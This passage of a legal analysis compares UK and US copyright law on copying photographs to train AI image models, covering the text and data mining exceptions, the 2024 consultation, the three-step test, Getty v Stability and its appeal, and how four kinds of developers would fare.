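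Technical locks are a bigger obstacle. *The UK copyright exemption for text and data mining vs the DMCA* (2016) describes how copy protection on digital novels can stop researchers from using the exception. The CDPA separately prohibits breaking such locks. A researcher can complain to a government minister, who can order the owner to provide access, but this procedure does not apply to works supplied on demand over the internet on agreed contractual terms, so it would rarely help with an online picture library.

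### Does a public web page give lawful access?

The CDPA does not define lawful access. Government guidance quoted in Swansea University's *What is text and data mining?* equates it with already having "the right to read the work", and adds that researchers must still buy subscriptions. For a photograph, the equivalent is the right to view it. A photographer who puts a picture on an open page lets anybody look at it, so a researcher who visits the page probably has lawful access. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported this reading when it gave works "made freely available on the internet" as an example of lawful access under a proposed exception with the same requirement.

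According to a January briefing by DLA Piper (2026), lawful access can come from a licence or from permission in a site's terms. A term that bans scraping restricts copying, so it is unenforceable against a qualifying researcher. But a site's terms might instead allow visitors to view its pictures only for personal enjoyment. The owner could argue that this term limits access, and that the researcher therefore never had lawful access. If that argument succeeded, any owner could avoid the ban on contractual restrictions by rewording its terms. A court would probably be reluctant to accept the argument for a page that anyone can open without logging in. The owner of a site with a paywall or registration would have a better case against someone who got around it.

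Some rightsholders told the government that permission to use a work for one purpose, such as listening to streamed music, should not extend to data mining. If this was meant as a reading of section 29A, it is hard to reconcile with the guidance, which treats the right to read a work as enough.

It is less clear whether a lab has lawful access to photographs that someone has republished without permission. A crawler cannot reliably tell them from authorised copies, and a person who merely looks at one does not infringe copyright. Singapore's exception protects users who did not know that a copy was infringing, but the CDPA does not address the point. In March 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that a new exception could expressly exclude copies uploaded without permission, which implies that the present wording leaves some doubt. A lab that knowingly used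 a pirate archive would have a weak claim to lawful access. A lab that collected a few unauthorised copies while crawling ordinary websites would have a better but still uncertain claim.

### Is training a generator "analysis"?

A program that checks whether a caption fits a picture, or measures skin tones in film posters, is plainly analysing the pictures. Training a classifier is similar, because the software identifies which features distinguish one group of pictures from another.

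Training an image generator involves much the same calculation. "Computational analysis" is a broad phrase, and section 29A does not require the result to be a table of findings. The government's proposals support this reading, because they would have permitted AI training through exceptions for "data mining", the government's usual name for what section 29A covers. CREATe, the copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that the existing exception "can be interpreted as permitting certain AI training activities" but does not cover a model's whole lifecycle.

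A photographer could answer that data-mining exceptions exist to let people extract facts and trends, which copyright does not protect, while a generator learns to make attractive pictures from how photographers composed theirs. This is a serious policy point but a weaker reading of the statute, which permits analysis of "anything recorded in the work". A photograph records its composition and lighting as much as its subject.

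The research condition gives the photographer a more promising argument. A lab that trains a generator to test a new training method, and publishes the results, is doing research. If the lab instead wants a working generator for people to use, the analysis is a step in building a tool. On this view, whether the exception covers training a generator depends on the lab's purpose.

Memorisation could also be a difficulty, as it is under section 28A. If the model contained a copy of the picture, the lab would have to show that it made that copy for analysis too, even though it had already finished analysing the picture.

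### Sharing the pictures and selling the model

The ban on transferring copies affects ordinary academic work. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* tells researchers never to share copies made under the exception, but says they can normally publish their code and findings. A lab could therefore publish web addresses and caption scores, as LAION did. CLIP embeddings are probably safe to publish too, but Stable Diffusion's latents are not, because they are much more likely to count as copies. The lab could not send its pictures to a reviewer checking the results, or to a partner at another university, unless the copyright owners agreed.

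What counts as a transfer within a single project is less clear. Because section 29A allows one person to make a copy for another to analyse, a technician can presumably hand files to a colleague. A lab that rents GPUs has to upload its images to the provider's computers. It could argue that it keeps control of the files and that the provider only stores them, but the section does not mention this situation.

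The CDPA clearly prohibits selling the stored pictures or offering them for sale. It treats them as infringing copies for the purposes of that sale, even though the lab made them lawfully. Loading the pictures again to train a commercial model would also infringe, because the lab would be using the copies for a new purpose.

Section 29A does not address selling a model trained on the pictures. Its restrictions apply to "the copy", and on the High Court's reasoning in *Getty*, the model's weights are not a copy. A lab whose purpose was genuinely non-commercial when it copied the pictures could therefore probably sell the model later, as under fair dealing. If the weights contained a memorised photograph, however, handing over the model would transfer a copy, and selling it would be dealing in one. The High Court's ruling may not be final, since Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in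 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, asked the government for guidance that anyone commercialising such a model must first license the works it was trained on. That would stop companies from using universities to obtain training that they could not lawfully do themselves. But the section contains no such condition, so guidance alone probably could not impose one. The requirement would also make a lab's discoveries harder to use, because the lab would have to trace the owners of millions of pictures years after copying them.

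### The 2022 plan and the 2024 consultation

In June 2022 the government announced that it would extend the exception to data mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022) describes a typical project as downloading works, formatting and analysing them, building new datasets and keeping the source data for verification. Companies with lawful access to the works could have made the copies needed for these steps without a licence, and owners could not have opted out. Musicians, publishers and picture agencies objected strongly, and ministers dropped the plan in early 2023. The government then tried to broker a voluntary code between developers and rightsholders, but the talks had failed by February 2024.

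The Labour government elected that July tried again with a consultation, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and received 11,520 responses. The government set out four options and said it preferred the last. The table shows the share of support for each option, as reported by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, alongside the main objections.

| Option | What it would do | Support | Main objection |
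|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Leave copyright law as it is | 10% | Developers face more risk in the UK than in countries with wider exceptions |
| 1. Stronger copyright | Require a licence for training in all cases | 81% | Some developers might withhold their models from the UK |
| 2. Broad exception | Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | Less than 3% | Owners could no longer charge for most training in the UK |
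| 3. Exception with opt-out | Allow data mining for any purpose unless the owner objects in a form that machines can read | 3% | Creators thought the opt-out impractical, and some developers feared that too many owners would use it |

Most responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries, and many used or adapted template letters, so the 81% does not measure public opinion. Many respondents who chose option 1 were satisfied with the existing rights and did not want new restrictions on copying. They wanted developers to disclose their training data so that owners could enforce those rights.

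### What each side argued

Developers' arguments were mostly about investment and competition. OpenAI said that exceptions such as fair use had allowed it to invest in the US, and that similar certainty would attract investment to Britain. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, argued that developers would train on British works abroad anyway, and that the UK would miss the economic benefit. The option of training abroad is a good reason to doubt that stricter British law alone would protect photographers. It also makes it doubtful that looser law would bring much training to Britain, since developers that already have a suitable place to train would have little need to move.

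Rightsholders objected that developers would use their works, without paying, to make products that compete with them. UK Music said consent "must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out burdensome for individuals and impossible for those with large numbers of works. Opting out is a particular problem for photographers because an opt-out signal on their own site does not cover the copies of their pictures that often appear on clients' websites, on social media and in news stories.

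To solve this, many rightsholders wanted an opt-out to follow the work wherever it appeared. OpenAI replied that it would then have to recheck its data before every training run and remove anything newly reserved. This extra work would fall mainly on developers that keep their files. A developer that deleted its images after each run and downloaded them again for the next would see the current opt-outs with each download, though repeated downloading has its own drawbacks.

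Some developers thought so many owners would opt out under option 3 that the exception would be nearly useless, while rightsholders thought most owners would be unable to opt out. Both could be partly right, because large agencies have the staff and software to reserve their catalogues and individual illustrators often do not. The exception might then have given developers free use of pictures whose owners were least able to object, while the most valuable collections still required a licence.

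Researchers' proposals differed from those of both sides. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance asked for section 29A to cover public-private partnerships, peer review and accuracy checks. The BioIndustry Association said that anyone who has lawfully acquired information should have the same right to analyse it by machine as by reading it. The legal academics Emily Hudson and James Parish proposed reforms that would support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" rather than look-alike essays and images. These proposals would help a lab studying medical scans much more than a company selling generated illustrations, so they would cost picture agencies less.

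### The three-step test

Britain's treaty obligations limit how wide an exception Parliament can create. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement both contain a *three-step test*. Under it, an exception must:

1. be confined to certain special cases;
2. not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work;
3. not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the right holder.

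An exception must pass all three steps. The leading decision is a WTO panel's ruling in 2000 on an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without a licence. On the first step, the panel said that a special case must be clearly defined and narrow, and the law failed because it covered most American bars and restaurants. On the second, the panel asked whether the permitted use competes with the ways owners normally earn money from a right, including ways likely to become important. On the third, it asked whether owners would lose an unreasonable amount of income.

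The British Copyright Council, which represents rightsholders, cited this ruling when it told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that options 2 and 3 would fail every step. The argument is stronger against option 2, which would let any company copy any lawfully accessible work for any data mining. Developers can point out that the EU, Japan and Singapore already have exceptions for commercial data mining, and that no WTO panel appears to have ruled against one. But only Singapore's exception is close to option 2, because owners can opt out of the EU's, and Japan's excludes uses that unreasonably prejudice them.

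For images, much depends on whether selling training licences is a normal way to exploit a photograph. Developers can object, as they do in the US, that a licence fee is owed only if the law requires a licence. This objection is weaker for a stock photograph than for a holiday snap that nobody would have licensed, because the WTO panel looked at how owners actually earn money, and picture agencies already earn substantial sums from training licences.

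Section 29A itself is unlikely to fail the three-step test, since it applies only to non-commercial research and forbids passing on the copies. A wider exception could reduce the harm to owners by making developers pay either a levy, as researchers at Bournemouth University have proposed, or a fee set by law, as India is considering. Payment would help with the third step but not necessarily the second, because a compulsory fee could still displace licences that agencies now negotiate for themselves.

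Only governments can bring a WTO case, so a photographer could not use the test to have a British exception struck down. But British judges try to read ambiguous legislation consistently with the UK's treaties, so a judge unsure whether section 29A covered a free public image generator might prefer the narrower reading.

### The 2025 Act and the March 2026 report

Copyright and AI became a major issue while Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025. The resulting Act did not change copyright law, but it required the government to publish two documents: an assessment of the economic impact of all four options on copyright owners, developers and users (section 135), and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development (section 136). According to DSIT's December 2025 progress report, *Copyright and artificial intelligence*, the section 136 report had to include proposals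 on matters such as technical standards and access to data. *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the deadline as nine months starting on 19 June 2025. The government published both documents on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

A week earlier, a House of Lords committee had recommended that the government put licensing first, reject an exception for commercial data mining and make transparency compulsory, according to Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

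The government was much less definite and named no new preferred option. In its report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and that it would not pursue the broad exception "at this time". It also saw little reason to narrow sections 28A and 29A, because it did not think they significantly hindered licensing and because technology firms and researchers rely on them for work unrelated to AI.

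The economic evidence did not favour any one option. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any of them. The government expects the broad exception to do most for the growth of the AI sector, but warns that it could reduce investment in creative work. It also says that under the existing law the licensing market would probably grow, but copyright would remain "a significant constraint" on training general-purpose models in Britain. The government knew of no leading general-purpose model being trained in a British data centre, so there was little domestic experience to study.

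DLA Piper (2026) noted in March that neither document addresses whether AI training infringes copyright under existing law. Developers can learn from them what ministers might do next, but would still have to work out from the CDPA whether their training copies were lawful.

### A narrower exception

Among those who proposed an alternative, the most popular was an exception for particular uses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described an exception that could allow copying to develop or use a model as an analytical tool for science and research, but not to generate works that compete with the originals. It could also cover public-interest uses such as detecting harmful pictures online. The department expected small British companies and individual developers to benefit most, because many adapt existing models to specific tasks and cannot easily do that work abroad.

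For images, this would treat classifiers and generators differently, which section 29A does not. A company with lawful access to medical scans could train software to find tumours in them without licensing every scan, but it would still need a licence to train an image generator that competes with a picture agency.

The line between analytical and generative models would be hard to maintain once a model exists, because one can be built into the other, as part of CLIP was in Stable Diffusion. If the new exception restricted only the use of the copies, as section 29A does, a company could lawfully train an analytical model and then build it into a generator. To prevent this, Parliament would also have to restrict how people use the model, which would be a new kind of rule in British copyright law. The government said that it needed more evidence before it could define or assess such an exception.

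### Developments since March 2026

The follow-up work so far concerns control and disclosure more than exceptions. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* lists a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, a review of the tools creators can use to control their works online, and a working group for small creative organisations. The government replied on 27 August to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which calls for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training. The government said the review was continuing and would consider such a duty, but it did not commit to changing copyright law.

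After a government reorganisation, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, asked in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) which minister and department now led on the subject. She also asked when the review of creators' tools would appear, and requested answers by 30 October. As of early December 2026, no bill to widen section 29A appears to be before Parliament.

In the US, current proposals also focus on disclosure. The TRAIN Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether developers have trained on their works. It would not change the fair use test, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

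## Training abroad and using the model in the UK

The UK exceptions matter only if the copying happens in the UK, wherever the developer or photographer lives. Section 16 of the CDPA gives a copyright owner exclusive rights over acts done in the United Kingdom, so saving a British photographer's picture to a server in Virginia does not infringe UK copyright. American law governs that copy, and the developer can rely on fair use.

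People in Britain can still use a model trained in Virginia. Getty Images v Stability AI was the first case in which a British court considered whether importing such a model infringes copyright.

### What Getty claimed and what it dropped

Getty sued Stability, an English company, in January 2023. According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of pictures from its websites and used them to train Stable Diffusion. It claimed that the training copies and some of the model's outputs infringed copyright. It also sued over its database right and its trade marks, for passing off (misleading customers about where a product comes from), and for *secondary infringement* (importing or dealing in an infringing copy that someone else made).

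Stability always said that the training had taken place abroad. In July 2023 it asked the court to reject the training and secondary infringement claims without a trial, but Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused, and the case went to trial in June 2025.

Stability donated computing time to the CompVis researchers on a cluster that Amazon Web Services ran outside the UK. According to Stability, training there involved both files saved to Amazon's storage service and temporary copies in GPU memory, so a ruling on that training could have shown how section 28A treats each kind of copy.

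Getty abandoned the training claim shortly before closing submissions, accepting that it had no evidence of training or development in the UK. It also dropped the outputs claim. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, so Getty already had most of what it could have won. The database right claim depended on the other two and ended when they did.

In a short follow-up ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court, 2025), Smith formally dismissed these claims because Getty had pursued them through the whole trial at great expense. She also recorded in the order that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest a court had decided them. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls this "a remarkable outcome" for a case that was supposed to define the law on AI and copyright.

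Other claimants may have the same difficulty. The copyright owner must prove that copying took place in the UK, but the developer holds the records of which machines it used. Early development work may provide evidence. An expert told the High Court that developers typically store the dataset on a desktop or laptop at that stage. If an engineer stores it on a laptop in London, UK law governs those copies even if the main training run takes place in the US.

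A claimant who cannot prove copying in Britain might still be able to sue there under foreign law. In a 2011 dispute over Stormtrooper helmets from *Star Wars*, the Supreme Court held that English courts can hear a claim for infringing a foreign copyright if they have jurisdiction over the defendant. A Munich court recently heard such a claim about music, brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court applied US fair use to copies Suno had made in the US and found that they infringed. An English court hearing such a claim would likewise apply fair use, not the UK exceptions. Getty has chosen to pursue its training claim in California.

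### The secondary infringement claim

Secondary infringement was the only copyright claim left for the judge to decide. Section 22 of the CDPA covers importing an infringing copy into the UK, other than for private and domestic use. Section 23 covers selling or distributing an infringing copy, or possessing one in the course of a business. Both sections require "an article" that is "an infringing copy", and a defendant who knows or has reason to believe that it is one.

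Under section 27(2), an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. An imported article is also an infringing copy under section 27(3) if making it in the UK "would have constituted an infringement". Suppose a foreign printer lawfully prints a novel whose copyright has expired in that country but not in the UK. Copies imported into the UK are infringing copies, because printing them in the UK would have infringed copyright.

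Getty applied the same reasoning to Stable Diffusion:

1. The model's weights are an article, even though they are only data.
2. People in the UK downloaded the weights, and so imported them.
3. Making the weights involved copying Getty's pictures, which would have infringed copyright in the UK.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, whether or not they contain any picture.
5. Stability knew how the weights had come about.

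In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, that downloading the model counts as importing it, and that Stability knew enough to be liable. She dismissed the claim because she did not accept that the weights were an infringing copy.

### Why a download can be an "article"

The CDPA does not define "article". Stability argued that it means a physical object, as it does in many other statutes. Getty replied that people also speak of a newspaper article or an article of the constitution. Smith thought the word had no clear meaning on its own and looked at how the Act uses it. An electronic file can be a copy under section 17, so if an article had to be physical, copyright owners would lose protection against someone who dealt in electronic copies by electronic means.

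She also relied on the principle that a statute is "always speaking", so courts normally apply its words to later technology. In 1988 people stored electronic copies on floppy disks and magnetic tape, and she treated cloud storage as a newer form of the same thing. Stability objected that nobody can import or possess something intangible. It cited a case about imported shoes and others about ordinary property law, but none concerned these words in the CDPA.

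Her premise that cloud storage has "no physical instantiation" is doubtful, because a file in the cloud sits on a disk in a data centre. Her conclusion doesn't depend on this premise, because a download brings data into Britain, not a disk, wherever the data came from.

Popple and Acton (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, think it quite possible that the Court of Appeal will disagree with Smith, especially if the judges consult the parliamentary debates on the CDPA, which she declined to do. They suggest that Parliament may have meant the rules on primary infringement, which cover the copying itself, to deal with intangible copies. This is plausible because anyone who downloads a pirated photograph in Britain makes a new copy there and needs an exception for it. But those rules would not help Getty against model weights that contain no photograph.

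### Why the weights are not an "infringing copy"

Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion is not a copy of Getty's pictures and does not store any of them. Professor Brox, an expert witness, compared sizes to show why a model cannot hold all its training pictures. The pictures in LAION-5B take up around 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first Stable Diffusion models take up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. This does not rule out that the weights hold some pictures, and the experts agreed that the model can produce near-identical copies of some training images. But Getty had no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures.

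Getty relied instead on the wording of section 27, which defines an infringing copy by how someone made it, not by what it contains. In *Sony v Ball*, the case about PlayStation chips, Mr Justice Laddie had said that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made" and need not remain a copy. Getty argued that if a memory chip could be an infringing copy after holding a game for a split second, it should not matter that the weights retain no pictures.

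Smith thought the chip showed the opposite, because it was an infringing copy only while it contained the game, whereas the weights had never contained a Getty picture. In her view, an infringing copy must be a copy, at least for a moment. The Act defines "infringing copy", but she held that the ordinary meaning of "copy" still helps to interpret that definition, a principle she took from a pensions case.

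She also gave "making" a narrow meaning. Training determines the values of the weights, but she held that the relevant act under section 27 is producing the final record of those values. That act reproduces no photographs. The copying during development was therefore "of no relevance" to whether the weights were an infringing copy. On this reasoning, when a model reaches Britain, its developer's position is the same whether it kept every picture for years or overwrote each one within a second.

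Getty warned that developers could evade UK copyright by copying abroad and importing the resulting models. Smith answered that Parliament cannot have meant the law to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. That is a little circular, since the dispute was about what Parliament meant by "infringing copy". A better answer is that Parliament left foreign copying to foreign law, with an exception only for certain imported articles.

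Getty's reading would also be hard to limit to AI models. If the copying that Connectix's engineers did while developing the Virtual Game Station would have infringed copyright in Britain, a shop that imported the program there might have been dealing in an infringing copy of Sony's BIOS, even though the program contained none of Sony's code. Getty could reply that training is different because each picture directly changes the weights, whereas the engineers studied the BIOS and then wrote their own program. This difference is real, but nothing in section 27 refers to it.

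Smith also found Stability liable for trade mark infringement, because early versions of the model sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermarks. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* describes the infringement as "extremely limited" and "historic".

### Downloads, hosted services and knowledge

Smith also decided the remaining facts, in case a higher court disagreed with her about the weights. She found that British users had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and that Stability had distributed several versions through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It did not matter for section 27(3) whether Stability or the user did the importing.

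Users of DreamStudio, Stability's own web service, type a prompt in Britain, a server abroad runs the model, and only the finished picture comes back. No copy of the weights enters the UK, so Smith held that the service could not involve secondary infringement, however the law treats the weights. If Getty wins its appeal, Popple and Acton expect developers to be able to avoid liability by hosting their models abroad. That would suit a company that sells access to its model, but not one that gives its weights away for others to run and adapt.

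On knowledge, Smith found that Stability knew or had reason to believe that LAION's pictures came from the web without their owners' consent, and that some had Getty's watermark. In June 2022, two months before the model's release, its staff had discussed removing watermarks from the dataset and a possible "PR/legal fight". Other developers may also find it hard to deny knowledge, since most know where their training data came from.

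### The appeal

On 16 December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds. Smith said that the appeal raised a question of interpretation on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and that the answer could affect other software as well as AI models. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings.

By then each side had spent more than £7 million, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). The court ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs. Few photographers could afford to bring such a case alone.

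The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026 and does not appear to have given judgment by early December. Popple and Acton say that its decisions usually follow within a month or two, so judgment could come by about mid-January 2027.

Popple and Acton's account of Getty's grounds suggests that the appeal is mainly about how to read a definition. Getty says that section 27 clearly defines an infringing copy without requiring it to be a copy, and that Smith wrongly brought in that requirement from section 17. It also says that she looked only at the finished weights, not their development, and never properly analysed what "making" means. Stability's main answer, which Smith accepted, is that the word "copy" must mean something. Popple and Acton also expected Stability to argue again that an article must be tangible. If the Court of Appeal accepted that argument, Stability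 would win even if Getty were right about infringing copies.

The music industry intervened in the appeal. Section 27 applies to songs and recordings as well as photographs, so a ruling for Getty could also cover music generators. Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty’s UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap* said that Getty's argument could have let other copyright owners sue AI platforms operating in the UK, wherever the platforms had trained their models. That overstates the argument's reach, given Smith's finding on DreamStudio. A ruling for Getty would help musicians against generators that people download, but probably not against a service that runs entirely on foreign servers.

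The Court of Appeal will not decide whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of pictures, because Getty conceded at trial that it does not. In the Munich case against Suno, the judges found that Suno's model had memorised songs and compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file. The conflict with *Getty* is smaller than The Freelance suggests when it calls the ruling a direct contradiction, because GEMA set out to prove memorisation and Getty did not allege it. If another British claimant proved that a model's weights contained a particular photograph, anyone who downloaded the weights in Britain would also have copied the photograph there, and the claimant might not need section 27.

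### How Getty's reading would apply UK exceptions to copies made abroad

If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading, British courts will have to judge foreign training as if it had happened in the UK. Fair use would be no defence, even if an American court had already found the training fair. The UK exceptions would apply instead, because copying within an exception does not infringe. No British court appears to have applied section 27(3) to training in this way, so the results have to be inferred from the section's wording.

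Section 28A might have covered the brief copies made in GPU memory while training Stable Diffusion, but probably not the files on Amazon's storage service if Stability kept them for repeated use. Getty would need to prove only one kind of infringing copy in the making of the weights, so a defence covering only the brief copies would not protect Stability. Fair dealing for research and section 29A would hardly help with the later versions, which Stability trained commercially.

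The first version is less clear, because university researchers trained it on Stability's cluster. In a 1980 case about imported records, decided under an earlier Act, the judge asked whether the actual maker would have infringed by making them in Britain. If courts took the same approach to section 27(3), the researchers could argue that their own purpose was non-commercial. A court might answer that the researchers knew a company was paying for the computing and planned to build products on the result.

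Under Getty's reading, how long a developer keeps training images abroad could affect its liability in the UK. Suppose one American developer streams images into memory and overwrites them within seconds, while another keeps them on disk for the next model. Both might win or lose on US fair use for the same reasons. But when their weights reached the UK, the first would have at least an arguable defence under section 28A, and the second would probably have none. A developer relying on the defence would have to prove in a British court what its foreign machines stored and when they deleted it.

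If a picture agency's licence allowed training in the US but not in the UK, a model trained in the US might become an infringing copy when it was brought into the UK, because the same training there would have fallen outside the licence. Developers would therefore need licences that also cover training in the UK.

Users could also become liable. A British design studio that keeps the weights on its own computers possesses them in the course of a business, and could infringe copyright under section 23 once it has reason to believe they are an infringing copy. Popple and Acton include this risk to third parties among the consequences the judges will presumably consider. The risk is a practical argument for Smith's narrower reading, but not a reason to ignore the words of the statute if they are clear.

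### If Getty loses

According to Slaughter and May, the immediate effect of Smith's ruling is that importing a pre-trained model is not secondary infringement if the developer trained it abroad and the weights do not store the work. A commercial developer that cannot satisfy any UK exception can therefore train in another country and distribute the weights in Britain. The table shows how much would change if Getty won, assuming the Court of Appeal leaves Smith's other findings unchanged.

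| What the developer does | If the High Court's ruling stands | If Getty's reading prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad and runs the model on foreign servers | No secondary infringement | Probably the same, since no weights enter the UK |
| Trains abroad and offers weights that store no pictures for download in the UK | No secondary infringement | Secondary infringement, if the training would have infringed in the UK and the developer has reason to know it |
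| Trains abroad and offers weights that store a memorised photograph | Possible infringement of that photograph's copyright | The same, and possible infringement of other training pictures too |
| Trains in the UK | UK law governs the training copies, but weights that store no pictures are not an infringing copy | UK law governs the training copies, and the weights may also be an infringing copy unless an exception covers the training |

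The developer would still have to comply with the law of the country where it trained the model. A company that lost on fair use in California could owe damages there, even if British users could lawfully download its model. Parliament could also regulate imported models, but the government did not commit to changing copyright law in its March 2026 report.

If Getty loses, the UK exceptions will matter mostly to people who cannot easily move their training abroad, such as university labs and small companies. They will also matter to anyone in Britain who adapts an imported model. The High Court noted that expert users can download Stable Diffusion and train it further on their own data. If an illustrator's rival in Manchester trains the model on fifty of the illustrator's drawings, the rival makes new copies in the UK and needs a UK exception or a licence for them, even if the original model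 was lawful.

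## The same training run under both laws

A developer that can choose where to train needs to know how each country's law would treat the same copying. Suppose its script automatically downloads a million photographs from public web pages, computes and saves features from each one, and deletes the file. At the speed LAION reports for img2dataset, one machine could download a million pictures in about 12 minutes, so each file might last only minutes or hours. The developer has no licence, the pages need no login, and the sites' terms do not mention analysis. All the copying takes place in the country whose law applies.

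Each saved file is a copy in both countries, so the developer needs a defence. The available defences depend mostly on who the developer is and why it wants the features.

### Four developers

A university lab computes embeddings to study how photographers' use of colour has changed since 2000, and publishes its findings. In the US, the lab's purpose probably decides whether the copying is fair use. The research is non-commercial and its results cannot replace a photograph, and the Copyright Office considers such uses likely to be fair. In the UK, the lab can rely on section 29A if non-commercial research is its sole purpose. Its script should save each picture's credit with the file, even if the file is kept for only a minute. The lab's defence would probably succeed in both countries, unless a partner company planned to use the results in a product.

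A company trains a classifier on photographs of skin conditions to help doctors check whether a mole needs attention. A US court would probably ask whether the classifier competes with the source of the photographs. Ross lost on that question, but Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, before the appeal hearing, that Ross competed unusually directly with the owner of its training material. The classifier does not compete with the health blogs and news sites that published the photographs, so the company has a good fair use defence unless many of the photographs came from a business that sells labelled skin images for training.

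In the UK, the same company could not use fair dealing for research or section 29A because it is building a commercial product, so it would have to rely on section 28A, the temporary copies exception. Automatic deletion and software that outputs only labels help its case, but courts read the exception strictly, and the Hamburg court rejected a similar defence from LAION. The UK government assumes that developers usually need permission for training copies unless an exception applies, and Faegre Drinker's *Copyright and AI in the UK* (2026) gives developers the same warning. Neither discusses software that deletes each picture as it goes. The company is more likely to lose than win, but a judge could reasonably decide either way.

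A third developer trains a commercial image generator. It converts each photograph into a latent, deletes the photograph and trains on the saved latents for weeks. Deleting the photographs does little to help its legal position, because the latents are probably copies too. In the US, the result probably depends on market harm, and therefore on whether the court follows Judge Alsup or Judge Chhabria on market dilution. In the UK, the developer keeps the latents too long to fit easily within section 28A, and no other exception is likely to help.

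The fourth developer is a non-profit that publishes the pictures' web addresses, captions and embeddings, which companies later use to train generators. A US court would probably judge its copying separately from the companies'. The non-profit's position resembles Arriba's in *Kelly*, though close financial links to the companies would weaken its defence.

In the UK, the non-profit's position depends on its purpose when it made the copies. If it wanted only to support academic research, section 29A probably applies, even if a company later finds the dataset useful. If it built the dataset partly for companies, research was not the sole purpose, and it would have to rely on section 28A. In either country, a company that uses the published links to download the pictures needs its own defence.

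The table summarises these inferences. "Fairly certain" means that the statute or the precedents point clearly one way, "moderate" means that the other side has a good argument, and "low" means that either side could win. No result is more than fairly certain, because no court in either country appears to have decided such a case.

| Developer | Deciding test in the US | Likely US result | Deciding test in the UK | Likely UK result |
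|---|---|---|---|---|
| University studying images | Purpose of the use | Fair use (fairly certain) | Whether non-commercial research is the sole purpose (section 29A) | Lawful (fairly certain) |
| Company training a medical classifier | Whether the product competes with the source of the pictures | Fair use (moderate) | Whether the files are transient and serve a lawful use (section 28A) | Infringement (low) |
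| Company training an image generator | Harm to the market for pictures | Open (low) | Whether the saved latents are transient (section 28A) | Infringement (fairly certain) |
| Non-profit building a dataset | Whether the copying serves research or a company's product | Fair use (moderate) | Whether it had commercial use in mind when copying (section 29A) | Lawful if not; otherwise open under section 28A (low) |

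### Changing one fact at a time

If the developers keep the photographs, the outcome changes more under UK law than under US law. The medical company loses section 28A, its only realistic defence, and so does a non-profit that cannot use section 29A. The university's position hardly changes, because section 29A sets no deadline for deletion.

In the US, keeping the files does not by itself make a use unfair. Google kept its scans of library books, and a court still found its use fair. The risk is greater for a developer that keeps pictures for no particular purpose, as Anthropic kept books in *Bartz*. But those books were pirated, so the ruling may apply less strongly to a developer that kept pictures from public pages.

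If the photographs are behind a paywall, the university still has lawful access under section 29A when it subscribes and downloads them through its own account. If it gets around the paywall, it loses the section 29A defence. It may also face a separate claim under section 296ZA of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which gives copyright owners and the sites that publish their works the same rights against someone who knowingly circumvents a technical lock as they have against an infringer. Section 296ZA exempts some cryptography research but not data analysis.

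Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act also prohibits circumventing access controls, and courts have generally not accepted fair use as a defence to that claim. An official exemption lets university researchers unlock some films and e-books for data mining, but it does not cover photographs. Avoiding the subscription fee would also weaken a fair use defence to copyright infringement, since Alsup counted each pirated book against Anthropic as a lost purchase. All four developers would therefore be worse off in both countries.

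Finally, suppose the pages are public again but the sites' terms forbid analysis. UK law protects the university better than US law, because section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* makes such terms unenforceable. Section 28A has no equivalent rule, so the medical company could win on copyright and still owe damages for breach of contract. The site would first have to prove that a contract existed, which may be difficult if the crawler never clicked "I agree".

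No US statute makes these terms unenforceable. Some courts have held that federal copyright law overrides contract claims about copying, as the Second Circuit did in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), while others have enforced such contracts. The fair use analysis would probably stay much the same, but even a university could face a contract claim.

### US damages and the registration rule

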